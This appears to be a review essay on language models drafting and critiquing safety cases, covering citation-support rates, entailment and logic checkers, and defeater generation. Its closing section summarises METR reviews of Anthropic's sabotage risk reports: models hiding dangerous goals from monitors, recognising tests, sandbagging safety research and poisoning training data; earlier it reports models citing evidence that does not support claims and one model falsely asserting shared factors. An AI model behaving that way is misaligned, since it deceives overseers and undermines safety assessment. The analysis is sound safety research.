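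Both drafts follow the template, but each would be a problem in a safety review. A draft covering only a failed test would still fit the template if Model M's developer had run three tests and M had passed one. A draft that develops a branch the human author left open may hide that the work is unfinished.

Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues (2024) built this method into an online tool, described in *SmartGSN*. The user supplies a pattern and information about a system, and the tool drafts a case and draws it as an editable diagram. The researchers evaluated only whether the tool can recognise which pattern an existing case follows.

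### Newer drafting systems

In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang tried the pattern method on a bigger system, the open-source self-driving software Baidu Apollo. They first wrote a 38-element safety case by hand for the machine-learning component that predicts where other road users will go. To do this, they worked out how the component's five functions could fail, derived safety requirements and produced sixteen supporting documents. They then gave GPT-4o the patterns, a worked example and material from their own work, and asked it to write the same case. Its drafts had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to theirs, compared with 0.21 when GPT-4o had only a one-sentence request.

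People had already done the hazard analysis, so GPT-4o mostly had to assemble an argument from prepared material. Odu, Belle and Wang ask whether a language model can outperform human experts, but they use the experts' own case as the reference answer, so a model can at best match the experts. The reference case also has weaknesses, since Baidu Apollo's developers hadn't reviewed it and the researchers assumed that the component showed no erroneous behaviour in operation. Their case therefore omits the log that would record such behaviour, and a perfect copy would rest on the same assumption.

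More recent systems let the model look for the evidence itself. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that drafts arguments that a product complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The agent starts with one legal requirement and a short description of the product. It searches the company's documents, refines its queries based on what it finds, and writes the argument when it decides it has enough evidence. It uses a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, that runs on the company's own computers, so confidential documents stay there.

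Ikhwantri and colleagues tried the agent on a wildfire monitoring system made by a small company, Catalink, and it drafted 70 cases covering seven requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence, 307 (86%) pointed to a source. They say this measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. They treat the other 49 as signs of gaps in the company's documentation, which is a good use for them, although the agent could equally have failed to find some of the documents. They report no expert grades for the drafts.

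A stricter design keeps the model from deciding what goes into the record. In *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026), a language model proposes pieces of argument and a conventional program accepts or rejects them by fixed rules. Every claim must link to at least one piece of evidence from an approved source or be labelled as an assumption for a person to approve. Required steps must be present, claims must not contradict each other, and the record must show which model and prompt produced each part. When a draft breaks a rule, the program reports the violation and the model tries again.

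Moghaddam gives worked examples but does not measure how well the method works. The rules would stop the X-ray draft from citing certificates that nobody supplied. A draft about Model M could still cite the test log for the elicitation claim, because the log is real and comes from an approved source, and the program can check that a link exists but not whether the evidence supports the claim.

In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) describes a third approach, developed with John Rushby. A reasoning program builds the argument from a top claim, the structure of the system, the available evidence and a set of "theories". A theory is a reusable step of reasoning, such as splitting a system's requirements into functional and non-functional ones. Reviewers would then focus on whether each theory is valid and fits the system, since the program assembles the rest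 mechanically.

For that to work, somebody has to translate ordinary claims into logic. Bloomfield tested Google's Gemini Pro on 285 claims from real safety cases, asking it to reduce each to a subject, a verb and an object. When the results were translated back into English, 87% of the claims had kept their meaning, and 13% had changed or lost part of it. "Socio-technical-financial-political complexities", for example, became "complexities". Losing qualifiers like these can be serious. Without the words "novice", "meaningful" and "severe", Model M's top claim would mean something different and would probably be false.

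No published study appears to have tested a language model on drafting a safety argument about another language model. The closest subjects are the tyre-noise, eye-disease and trajectory-prediction components, which use machine learning but do one narrow job each. Suitable templates include the reusable ones Lee and colleagues offer for AI systems and the UK AI Security Institute's template for a cyber inability argument, which Feakins and colleagues describe. Models could probably fill these in quite fluently. The hard part would be the elicitation claim, which is needed because a language model can do worse on a test when the tester words the question badly. A case about an X-ray machine has no close equivalent to this claim.

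### The NASA review

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), from NASA's Langley Research Center, is the most thorough criticism of this research. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety had suggested that AI could generate certification documents automatically, and Graydon and Lehman wanted to know whether any scientific evidence supported such ideas.

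They found 14 works, including preprints, workshop papers and two theses. Seven proposed using language models to generate arguments, six to generate defeaters and four to translate parts of an argument into formal logic. Some proposed more than one use. Only eight described a study of whether the idea worked, and those studies used three kinds of test.

Four of the works quizzed the model on the notation. In one quiz, which matches Sivakumar and colleagues' description of their own, researchers asked GPT-4 nineteen questions, such as whether a parent element can have several children. They gave it an A, although it got the shapes for assumptions and justifications wrong. Knowing that goals go in rectangles is no evidence that someone can argue that an aircraft is safe, and Graydon and Lehman say that using such tests confuses the notation with the thing it represents. They also object that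 the answers are in manuals on the internet.

Six works checked whether the model could reproduce something a person had written. Graydon and Lehman make three objections to these replication tests:

- The published examples are older than the models' training data, so a model may be repeating what it has seen.
- The examples are small ones from academic papers, and real certification involves a great deal that they leave out. For aircraft there are separate standards for system development, safety assessment, software and hardware.
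- Nobody has shown that the examples are good arguments, so resembling them doesn't show that a draft is sound.

The remaining kind of test compares models or prompts with each other. This can improve a method, but the output is usually scored by its resemblance to a human-made example, so the same objections apply. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the tools remain experimental and that the studies had not shown them to work.

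The memorisation objection is the weakest of the three. If GPT-4o had memorised the published cases in Odu and colleagues' pattern study, asking for a case by the system's name should have produced more than a 5% character match, though giving it the pattern might still have triggered recall. And Odu, Belle and Wang wrote the Apollo case themselves for their study, so GPT-4o is very unlikely to have seen it in training.

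The objection about size still holds. The biggest case in these comparisons has 38 elements. According to a survey that Odu and colleagues cite, a case for an air traffic control system can run to over 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents. The objection about soundness also holds, for example against the Apollo study's assumption of error-free operation.

Graydon and Lehman also argue from the nature of language models, which in their view reproduce patterns from training data without regard for truth. Their example is a Google AI summary about safety cases for "PES", presumably programmable electronic systems, which discussed masks and gloves because it had confused the term with PPE (personal protective equipment). This argument is less convincing now, because the models in these studies are several generations old and one bad search summary is little evidence of what the best models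 can do today. But the criticisms of the tests don't depend on it. A much better model could score higher on all of the tests, and we still wouldn't know whether its arguments were sound.

Their other concern is about people, and better models don't remove it. Somebody who used to write the argument now supervises a machine that writes it, and researchers don't know how well people do this different task. The relevant measure is how well the people and the software perform together. Graydon and Lehman list fourteen open questions about this, including whether engineers would still notice counterevidence, and whether total costs would fall if the tool saves typing but the hard part is thinking. They also note that a fair comparison would include cheaper kinds of help, such as giving human authors good patterns and checklists.

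### The case for drafting tools

Human-written safety cases are not an especially high standard. A large one can take months to write, and the "paper safety" that engineers complain about existed long before language models. Catalink has to assess its own product under the Cyber Resilience Act without dedicated compliance staff, and its evidence is scattered across design documents, test reports and internal records. If a company like that doesn't use a model to write the first draft, its staff may have to write one in a hurry.

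Bloomfield distinguishes three ways in which people struggle with safety cases. Some produce a good case because the effort teaches them how the system works, while others produce a good case despite the struggle, which was mostly with handling complex documents. In the third kind, people struggle and the case is still bad. British nuclear regulators treat a safety case partly as a way for the operator to show that it understands its own plant, so a tool that produced an excellent document but left the operator without that understanding would defeat part of the purpose.

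This suggests using models to handle the documents and keeping people involved in the reasoning, though the two are hard to separate in practice. Suppose an engineer at Model M's developer has to write the elicitation claim. To do it properly, she opens the test logs and sees that every command stopped after ten seconds. If a model has already written a fluent claim and linked to the logs, she has less reason to open them. But a model could read all the logs, which she probably couldn't, and might find the problem first. Bloomfield thinks AI can help people understand a system in this way, but also warns that it is persuasive and can displace thinking.

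Despite their differences, Graydon and Lehman and Bloomfield agree that the value of a safety case lies in the thinking behind it, and both want experiments on how people work with these tools. The drafting studies since then haven't run those experiments. None measured whether an engineer who corrects a machine's draft produces a better case, or finishes sooner, than one who starts from scratch.

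None of these studies tested whether a model given evidence about an unsafe system would refuse to argue that the system was safe, though Ikhwantri and colleagues at least instruct their agent to be explicit about gaps. Researchers could test this easily by preparing two versions of Model M's evidence, identical except that one contains the ten-second limit, and counting how often each drafting model leaves the elicitation claim undeveloped when it should.

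## Evidence that does not support the claim it is cited for

A drafted safety argument can contain all the elements an expert would expect and still fail because the links between them don't hold. Hallucinated support is a stated link between evidence and a claim where the evidence doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Models cite real documents that don't fully support the claim much more often than they invent documents, and invented documents are the easier problem to fix.

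Model M's safety case could have four defects of this kind:

| Defect | In Model M's safety case | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence does not exist | A claim that M refuses dangerous requests cites a red-team report that nobody wrote | Try to open the report |
| The evidence concerns something else | The result claim cites scores from an earlier version of M | Compare the version and test conditions with those in the claim |
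| The evidence is relevant but too weak | The elicitation claim cites logs in which every command stopped after ten seconds | Read the logs and judge whether they are enough |
| A needed link is missing | The failed test leads straight to the top claim, with nothing on whether the test represents a real attack | Ask what else would have to be true |

A program can check whether a file exists, but finding a missing link requires thinking of something the safety case doesn't mention. The last row still counts as hallucinated support because its arrow links the failed test to the top claim, which the test alone cannot establish.

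### How often a citation supports its sentence

Most of the measurements are of "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. There seem to be no comparable figures for safety cases.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents had ever existed. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that test, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented, though some were probably real pages that the archive had missed.

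Dead links in citations turned out to be easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks web addresses and had them correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, and from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. The problem is even simpler for a safety team, which can check citations against its own files.

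It is much harder to get models to cite pages that support what they write. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated cited reports written by 14 models. Software checked whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and supported the sentence that cited it. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
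|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

If every supporting page is also relevant, about 46% of GPT-5.4's citations led to a relevant page that didn't support the sentence that cited it. A reader who skims a few of the linked pages would probably be reassured.

The true figures are probably somewhat better than this. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the writer may not have meant it to cover. But those problems don't explain why support fell when Onweller and colleagues let two models do more research. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the cited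 pages stayed on topic. That is a bad sign for safety cases that draw on hundreds of documents.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked at where the errors come from in three leading open-source research systems, in which separate AI agents search, take notes and write the report. AI-Q adequately supported 59% of the sentences that needed a citation, and the other two systems supported 29% and 7%. Steps that summarised one document at a time made errors in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled, while a step in AI-Q that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62%.

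About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the agent that assembled the report. About 30% of that agent's errors were statements its inputs didn't support. In the rest, the statement matched the inputs, but the agent had dropped a citation, given an incomplete one or relied on notes that had none. These citation errors are easier to repair because a supporting source may exist. In the weakest system, the final agent often attached a made-up statistic to a source that didn't contain it. The language model that sorted these errors agreed with people on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so the breakdown is approximate.

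### Right boxes, wrong arrows

The early drafting studies compared the text of machine drafts with human-written cases but didn't score the links between boxes. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) later scored boxes and links separately in two of those studies' drafts, which they attribute to GPT-4o.

Boxes in the human case were matched to boxes in the draft so that the total similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. Node recall is the share of human boxes that were matched. Links were compared only if the boxes at both ends had matches, to check whether the human case and the draft connected the same pairs.

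| Source of the drafts | Human cases | Machine drafts | Node recall | Link precision | Link recall | Link F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 2 | 32 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Odu and colleagues | 5 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that language models capture the content of an assurance case more reliably than its structure. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, though the conclusion may well be true.

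The biggest problem is that the datasets contained only the text of the boxes, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o infer the links afterwards with a new prompt. The link scores therefore reflect GPT-4o's inferences at least as much as the original drafting. The comparison also uses only seven human cases, and a draft that arranged the same claims in a different but equally sound way would score badly.

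Node recall may also be a poor measure of content. The pairing rule, as printed, has no minimum similarity, so it can pair two boxes that have almost nothing in common. Node recall would then mostly compare the number of boxes in each case. The drafts from Odu and colleagues' study average 17.1 boxes and the human cases 24.2, a ratio of 0.71, which is suspiciously close to the node recall of 0.75. Poor pairings would also lower the link scores, because those scores would compare boxes that don't correspond.

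The printed formula for link recall is also wrong. It divides by the number of links in the draft, which is the denominator for precision, so precision and recall would be identical. The reported values differ, so the formula is probably a misprint and the calculation probably used the number of links in the human case.

A separate test in the same study avoids the problem of reconstructed links by using only human-written cases. Ikhwantri and Marijan showed models pairs of boxes, half of the pairs linked, and asked which pairs were linked. The score is the chance that a model rates a random real link above a random false one, so guessing gets 0.5. Three small language models scored between 0.51 and 0.59. The best graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of connections as well as the text, scored 0.86. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, so these results are weak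 evidence about the best current ones, but they fit with how badly models do at finding links in essays and debates.

### Arguing without grounds

Zhang, Gray and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, tested whether eight models available in May 2025 would decline to write a legal argument that had no grounds.

The models had to argue trade secret disputes. Each case was a list of about twelve standard facts, called factors, such as "agreed not to disclose". To argue for the plaintiff, a model had to cite an earlier case that shared factors with the current one. It then had to answer for the defendant using another earlier case, and finally write the plaintiff's reply.

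In 30 of the problems, the current case had no factors in common with either earlier case, so there was no analogy to draw. The prompt told the models to say so and stop. GPT-4o did this 87% of the time, Qwen QwQ 57% and Llama 4 Maverick 50%. The other five models stopped 23% of the time or less, and three of them never did. A DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, and then claimed there were two.

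Most of the factors in these arguments were real, so a check for invented evidence would have passed much of the text. But Zhang and colleagues' accuracy scores for the arguments, from 85% to 99%, overstate their reliability. The scores count false statements about which case has which factor as a share of all the factors in the three cases, about 36. Llama 3 8B's 85% therefore means about five false statements per argument, and one is enough to create a false analogy.

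When there was a genuine argument to make, the models mentioned only 42% to 85% of the available factors. Some omissions are harmless because a good argument needn't mention everything, but in a safety case the omitted factors could include the facts that count against the claim.

Newer models would probably follow such an explicit instruction better. But a model drafting Model M's case has a harder task, because nobody tells it that whether there is an argument at all depends on a shared factor or a ten-second limit.

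### Drafting only from supplied documents

One remedy is to give the model a fixed set of documents and tell it to use nothing else. This should prevent most invented evidence, but it does less to stop the model from citing real evidence that doesn't support its claim. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites figures from the company Vectara, which tests how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a text they are given. In October 2026 the rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Better models therefore haven't reliably added less unsupported material.

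How much of each document a model sees also affects whether its citations support its claims. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports an experiment with a small model that had the correct sources. The cited source supported only 37% of the model's cited claims when it saw less of each source, and 58% when it saw more. The model also reached 58% with sources it had retrieved itself, so having the correct sources did not raise the percentage once it could read enough of each one.

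Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes that AI-Q's final agent worked from with extracts from the sources themselves. The share of sentences with adequate support rose from 65% to 70%, and the share of correct citations rose from 88% to 94%. The standard errors on the support figures are about four points each, so that gain could be due to chance. Telling the agent not to use uncited information raised support by the same amount.

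I would still expect the principle to matter for safety cases, and the reason is easy to see with Model M.

A summary of the test logs could easily leave out the ten-second limit, and a drafting model given only the summary could not find it.

### Checking one link at a time

An entailment check tests whether one text supports another. *ThinknCheck* (2026) uses a typical prompt. The model is given a document and a claim, and must reason briefly using only the facts in the document, then answer "yes" or "no". A reviewer could run a check like this on every link between a claim and its support in a safety case.

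The standard test for these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have marked as supported or unsupported by a document. The usual score is balanced accuracy:

- Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the checker they tested, report that it scores 79.5%, level with the best rival. Random guessing would score 50%. The checker combines the answers of three models, and it accepts 82% of supported claims and rejects 77% of unsupported ones. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a score of 77.6% for the open model Qwen3-32B, so the best scores have risen only slightly since October 2025.

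The part of the benchmark most like a safety report pairs long news articles with summaries of several sentences, which are mostly right but may have one detail wrong. On this part, Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, and one of its component models caught 21 on its own. A checker's verdicts can also change from one run to the next. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded claims as supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsupported, and 10% to 14% of the verdicts changed on a rerun.

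Even an imperfect checker can help a lot, because small error rates add up over a long argument. If Model M's safety case has twenty independent links, each 95% likely to hold, and the top claim needs all of them, the chance that they all hold is about 36%.

- Chance that all twenty hold: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a checker catches four in five bad links and the author replaces those with sound ones, the chance that any given link is bad falls from 5% to 1%.

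- Chance that all twenty hold after checking: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

This assumes that links fail independently and that the checker is equally likely to catch any bad link. If several links depend on the same misread log, failures will cluster, and the chance that all twenty hold will be higher than 36% before any checking. If the links either all hold or all fail, that chance is 95%. The checker will help less if it tends to miss the same bad links as the drafting model.

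A figure of 95% per link is also optimistic. At the 77% Claude Opus 4.5 achieved in the web reports, the chance that all twenty links hold is about 0.5% before checking and 39% afterwards. In a longer case with 400 links, even 99% per link gives only a 2% chance that every link holds, although a large safety case may have enough overlapping evidence to still hold up if a few links fail.

A checker that accepts 82% of sound links also raises false alarms. On average, one of the twenty links is bad and nineteen are sound, so the checker will flag about 3.4 sound links and catch the bad one four times in five. About four in five of its flags are therefore wrong. A reviewer can easily look into four flags, but the 400-link case would produce about 84.

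Entailment is also too strict a standard for many safety arguments, because evidence can support a claim without entailing it. A log showing that M failed forty tasks entails that M failed those tasks, but not that M lacks the skill they test. If a checker judges each inference separately, it will reject many reasonable arguments when it is strict and accept evidence that is too weak when it is lenient. It makes more sense to ask the checker whether M's failures show that it lacks the skill when combined with the claims that the testers tried hard enough to elicit the skill and that the tasks are representative of it. Only this joint check could reveal that the argument is missing a step.

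Ikhwantri and Marijan (2025), in *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure*, trained models to check entailment along the branches of assurance cases, but they used the higher claim as the premise and the material below it as the conclusion. If M can't help with a severe attack, it will probably fail the test, but a safety case needs to infer from M's failure on the test that it can't help with a severe attack.

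The study suggests that reviewers should look at the evidence first. When different language models wrote cases for the same legal requirement, the number of sub-claims differed by only 0.24 on average, while the number of pieces of evidence differed by 2.9.

### Translating the argument into logic

If people or models translate the claims into formulas, a program can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Chen, Deng and Du, in *Trusta*, describe a tool that does this. A language model drafts the sub-claims and formulas, people correct them, and a program called a constraint solver looks for a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. With premises F₁ to Fₙ and conclusion F, it tests whether this can be true:

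- F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ … ∧ Fₙ ∧ ¬F

A solver can check a step in a safety case by looking for values that make the premises true and the conclusion false. If it finds any, it returns them as a counterexample, and if none exist, the step is valid. Suppose a safety case claims that a system responds in under 2 seconds because it takes less than 1 second to process a request and less than 1.5 seconds to send the answer. The solver might return times of 0.9 and 1.4 seconds, which add up to 2.3 seconds, so the claim doesn't follow.

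Chen and colleagues tried the tool on a warehouse vehicle that has to brake for obstacles. The solver found a counterexample in which the vehicle had a speed of −2, because the formulas didn't require speed to be positive. A person added the condition and the step passed. The solver missed a more serious omission because none of the formulas included the goods on the vehicle, which could slide off if it braked too hard. GPT-4 had overlooked the goods when it broke the top claim down into sensors, brakes and control, and a person had to add them.

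Logic does catch errors that comparisons of wording miss. In one of Trusta's examples, the parent claim is that the goods will not slide. One of its sub-claims, revised by a person, is that braking produces more friction force than the shelf can provide, which would mean that the goods do slide. This sub-claim still scored 92 out of 100 for similarity to the reference text. A correct translation into formulas would have exposed the contradiction.

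For Model M, the premises might be:

```
Failed(M)
Represents(test)
Failed(M) and Elicited(M) and Represents(test) -> CannotHelp(M)
```

The solver would report that CannotHelp(M) doesn't follow, because Elicited(M) could be false. It would find this missing premise without any information about the ten-second limit. But if the developer adds Elicited(M) as a premise and cites the flawed logs, the argument passes, because the solver assumes every premise is true. It also assumes the rule in the third line, which is where most of the scientific disagreement would be.

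*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that can treat a claim as unestablished when nothing proves it. The tool records each statement as an object with a property in an environment. In "Model M, version 2, failed the test with a ten-second limit", the object would be the model version, the property would be failing the test, and the environment would include the time limit. Rules can then flag evidence about a different version or different conditions from those in the claim.

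One paper's introductory example is a safety case for letting a student, Tim, drive a teenager to a football game. The case could go wrong in three ways: a testimonial mentions a minor accident although the case claims there were none, Tim's licence is from a different state, and nothing covers the condition of the car. A program can catch the contradiction and the mismatched state once somebody has entered the details, but it can catch the missing evidence about the car only if somebody has written a rule that a safe journey needs a roadworthy one.

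All of this depends on the translation, which can lose part of a claim's meaning, as it did in Bloomfield's test of Gemini. Chen and colleagues assessed their formulas only through a case study, so their tool's error rate is unknown. Some steps may not translate at all. Ikhwantri and Marijan point out that assurance cases often involve qualitative judgement and uncertainty that constraint solvers can't fully handle. For example, a formula can record whether forty tasks are enough to represent real cyberattacks, but it can't determine the answer.

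## Finding objections to a safety argument

Checking the links in a safety argument can show that a cited document doesn't support a claim, but somebody also has to think of objections that the document never mentions. Language models produce long lists of plausible objections, and as early as 2024 a fairly weak model came up with most of the objections experts had written down. It is much less clear whether models find the objections that should change a reviewer's mind. Most studies have measured how closely a model's objections resemble those on a human list, or how well the model phrased them.

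### Asking for defeaters

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2023) tests GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of Eliminative Argumentation, a notation in which engineers write their doubts into the safety case and try to eliminate them. Besides rebutting and undercutting defeaters, the notation has undermining defeaters, which are doubts about the evidence itself. An undermining defeater for Model M might be "But a bug in the scoring program marked M's correct answers as failures."

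Two researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 22 questions about the notation an average rating of 1.40, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). Some questions asked for sample defeaters, but none required GPT-4 Turbo to attack a real safety case, a weakness Graydon and Lehman found in other notation quizzes.

Gohar and Lutz (2024) used two real cases in *CoDefeater*. They told GPT-3.5 to act as an expert safety analyst, gave it one claim at a time, and asked for every defeater it could find. One case covers the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and has 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other, a fragment about whether a small drone has enough battery charge for its mission, has 6 claims and 20 defeaters.

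Two raters then compared the model's defeaters with the human ones and marked each human defeater as a complete match, a partial match or no match. One human defeater for the drone was that the battery monitor might be inaccurate. A model defeater about a badly calibrated monitor would presumably count as a complete match, one about faulty electronics as a partial match, and one about strong wind as no match.

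GPT-3.5 completely matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17, or about 14%. That is impressive for an old model that was given no description of either system. But it could list any number of objections, and Gohar and Lutz don't report how many matched no human defeater, so the result measures recall but not precision. They mention that some objections were redundant or far-fetched, such as those about budget constraints.

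When asked for more objections about the drone, GPT-3.5 produced five feasible ones that the human list lacked. One was that the drone might have to dodge repeated interference, for example from birds, which do attack drones.

The model was weak at finding defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption. One collider claim relied on detecting the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one could give a false reading, but GPT-3.5's output assumed the choice was correct. The equivalent for Model M would be to question how thorough the testers were but not whether the test measures the right skill.

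Giving the model one claim at a time also hides how the evidence is supposed to support each claim. A model given only "The testers drew out M's full ability" can guess that the time limit was too short, but it would make the same guess about a test with no time limit. To find a real undercutting defeater, it needs the claim, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them.

It also makes it easy to mistake a hazard for a flaw in the argument. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) attributes this point to Graydon's criticism of this research. A hazard is a way for the system to fail or cause harm. Birds are a hazard to the drone, but they defeat the battery claim only if the safety case hasn't already allowed for a longer flight. A model given only the claim doesn't have that information. Its list may still be useful for hazard analysis.

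*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a project that gave GPT-4 whole fragments of an argument. Each defeater GPT-4 wrote had to state the flaw, its location and why it mattered. Reviewers assessed 171 defeaters from the collider case and a case for a car's adaptive cruise control. About 52% gave concrete information in all three parts, and about 5% were beyond repair.

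Eight practitioners also tried the tool while working on safety cases, and they added about 32% of its defeaters to their own cases. This share is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring precision. People alone found about 23% of the defeaters and the model alone found about 30%, which is a good reason to use both.

Viger argues that mistakes are less dangerous when finding objections than when drafting a safety argument, because a false objection creates false doubt instead of false confidence. This is right about a single objection, but a long list of weak objections can still create false confidence. Once its authors have answered them all, a safety case looks as if it has survived serious criticism, even if nobody has raised the strongest objection.

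### Rating the objections

People disagree about which objections are good. In the project Viger describes, reviewers scored each part of a defeater 0 if it was missing or unsuitable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how far two of the reviewers agreed. The two gave the same score to the "why" part of 42 of 75 cruise control defeaters (56%), when chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement.

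- Cohen's kappa: (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

Kappa was between 0.15 and 0.44 for the other parts. The raters didn't agree well, since they gave different marks to 44% of the objections, but kappa would have been fairly low even if they had, because most marks were 2s.

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training a program to rate the defeaters. They trained it mostly on defeaters that the two reviewers had rated the same, and tested it on 92 others, mostly ones the reviewers had disagreed on. They report an average F1 of 0.84 and conclude that the program makes the ratings more objective.

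The score of 0.84 is much less impressive than it sounds. The program reached it only because a mark counted as correct if it matched either reviewer, and the reviewers gave different marks to more than 60% of the parts in the test. For the "what" and "why" parts, which produced the score, neither reviewer gave any 0s in the test set, so they could disagree only between 1 and 2. The published counts imply that a program giving everything a 2 would have matched at least one reviewer about 93% of the time. The researchers' preferred program did so about 85% of the time. Measured against each reviewer separately, its F1 ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

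Even a program that gave these marks perfectly would measure only whether an objection is specific and reasonable, not whether it is true. The objection "The software cut off M's commands after ten seconds, too soon for a network scan to finish" would deserve a 2 in all three parts even if the real limit were ten minutes.

Safety cases also have no agreed number of correct defeaters. The collider case has 1.7 defeaters per claim and the drone fragment has 3.3, a difference that probably reflects how finely the authors divided their doubts as much as how doubtful the claims were. One analyst might write "the battery monitor is wrong", while another writes separate defeaters for a monitor that is miscalibrated, broken or slow. The same objections from a model would get a different recall score against each list.

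### Planting flaws on purpose

A test with planted flaws has a known number of right answers. An engineer could plant ten flaws in a good safety case for Model M, for example by citing scores from an earlier version of M, deleting the representativeness claim and putting the ten-second limit in the logs. A model that reads the damaged case might list 30 objections, 7 of which each identify a different planted flaw.

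- Recall: 7 / 10 = 70%
- Precision: 7 / 30 ≈ 23%

If each objection takes twenty minutes to investigate, a reviewer spends ten hours finding seven flaws. Ten hours is not long to spend on a decision about releasing a powerful model. The three missed flaws are the bigger worry, especially if the reviewer stops looking after finishing the list.

The 23% is a lower bound on the share of useful objections, because the original case may have had flaws that nobody planted. If experts judged that 8 of the other 23 objections were also right, the share would rise to 15 of 30, or 50%.

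Recall can also overstate a critic's ability, because a generic objection may match a planted flaw by luck. For example, "The testers may not have drawn out M's full ability" applies to almost every test of an AI model. To correct for this, evaluators can also run the critic on the undamaged case. If it raises four of its seven correct objections there too, only the other three show that it noticed the damage, so its recall of the ten planted flaws is better reported as 30% than 70%.

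None of the defeater studies above planted flaws or ran this kind of control. The method is limited because engineers can plant only the flaws they can think of, and deleting a paragraph may leave an obvious gap in the text. But it would show whether a critic is responding to the argument itself or just repeating common worries.

### What METR objects to

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are examples of expert criticism of AI safety arguments. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low while objecting to parts of the reasoning.

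METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR only "mostly" agreed with two of Anthropic's three main claims: that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

Anthropic's argument depended on Opus 4's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic argued that hiding a dangerous goal would take planning, and that the model could not plan well enough without writing the plan down, where monitors might catch it. METR replied that keeping quiet about a goal could be a simple habit picked up in training, which would need no written plan, and that recognising a test could be just as simple.

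Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters so much in these reviews because it is an undercutting defeater, like the ten-second limit in Model M's test. If Opus 4 behaves well because it recognises the test, its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The problem was more serious in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic had argued that generating new test scenarios for each run largely dealt with the risk. METR expected models to recognise such scenarios as artificial, and said the results were not very informative unless Anthropic investigated how often they did so and how it changed their behaviour.

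Anthropic had considered eight routes by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, and METR thought the arguments about three of them relied too heavily on the same assessment. Those three routes were deliberately underperforming across safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and manipulating decisions in major governments.

METR also found little evidence that put an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

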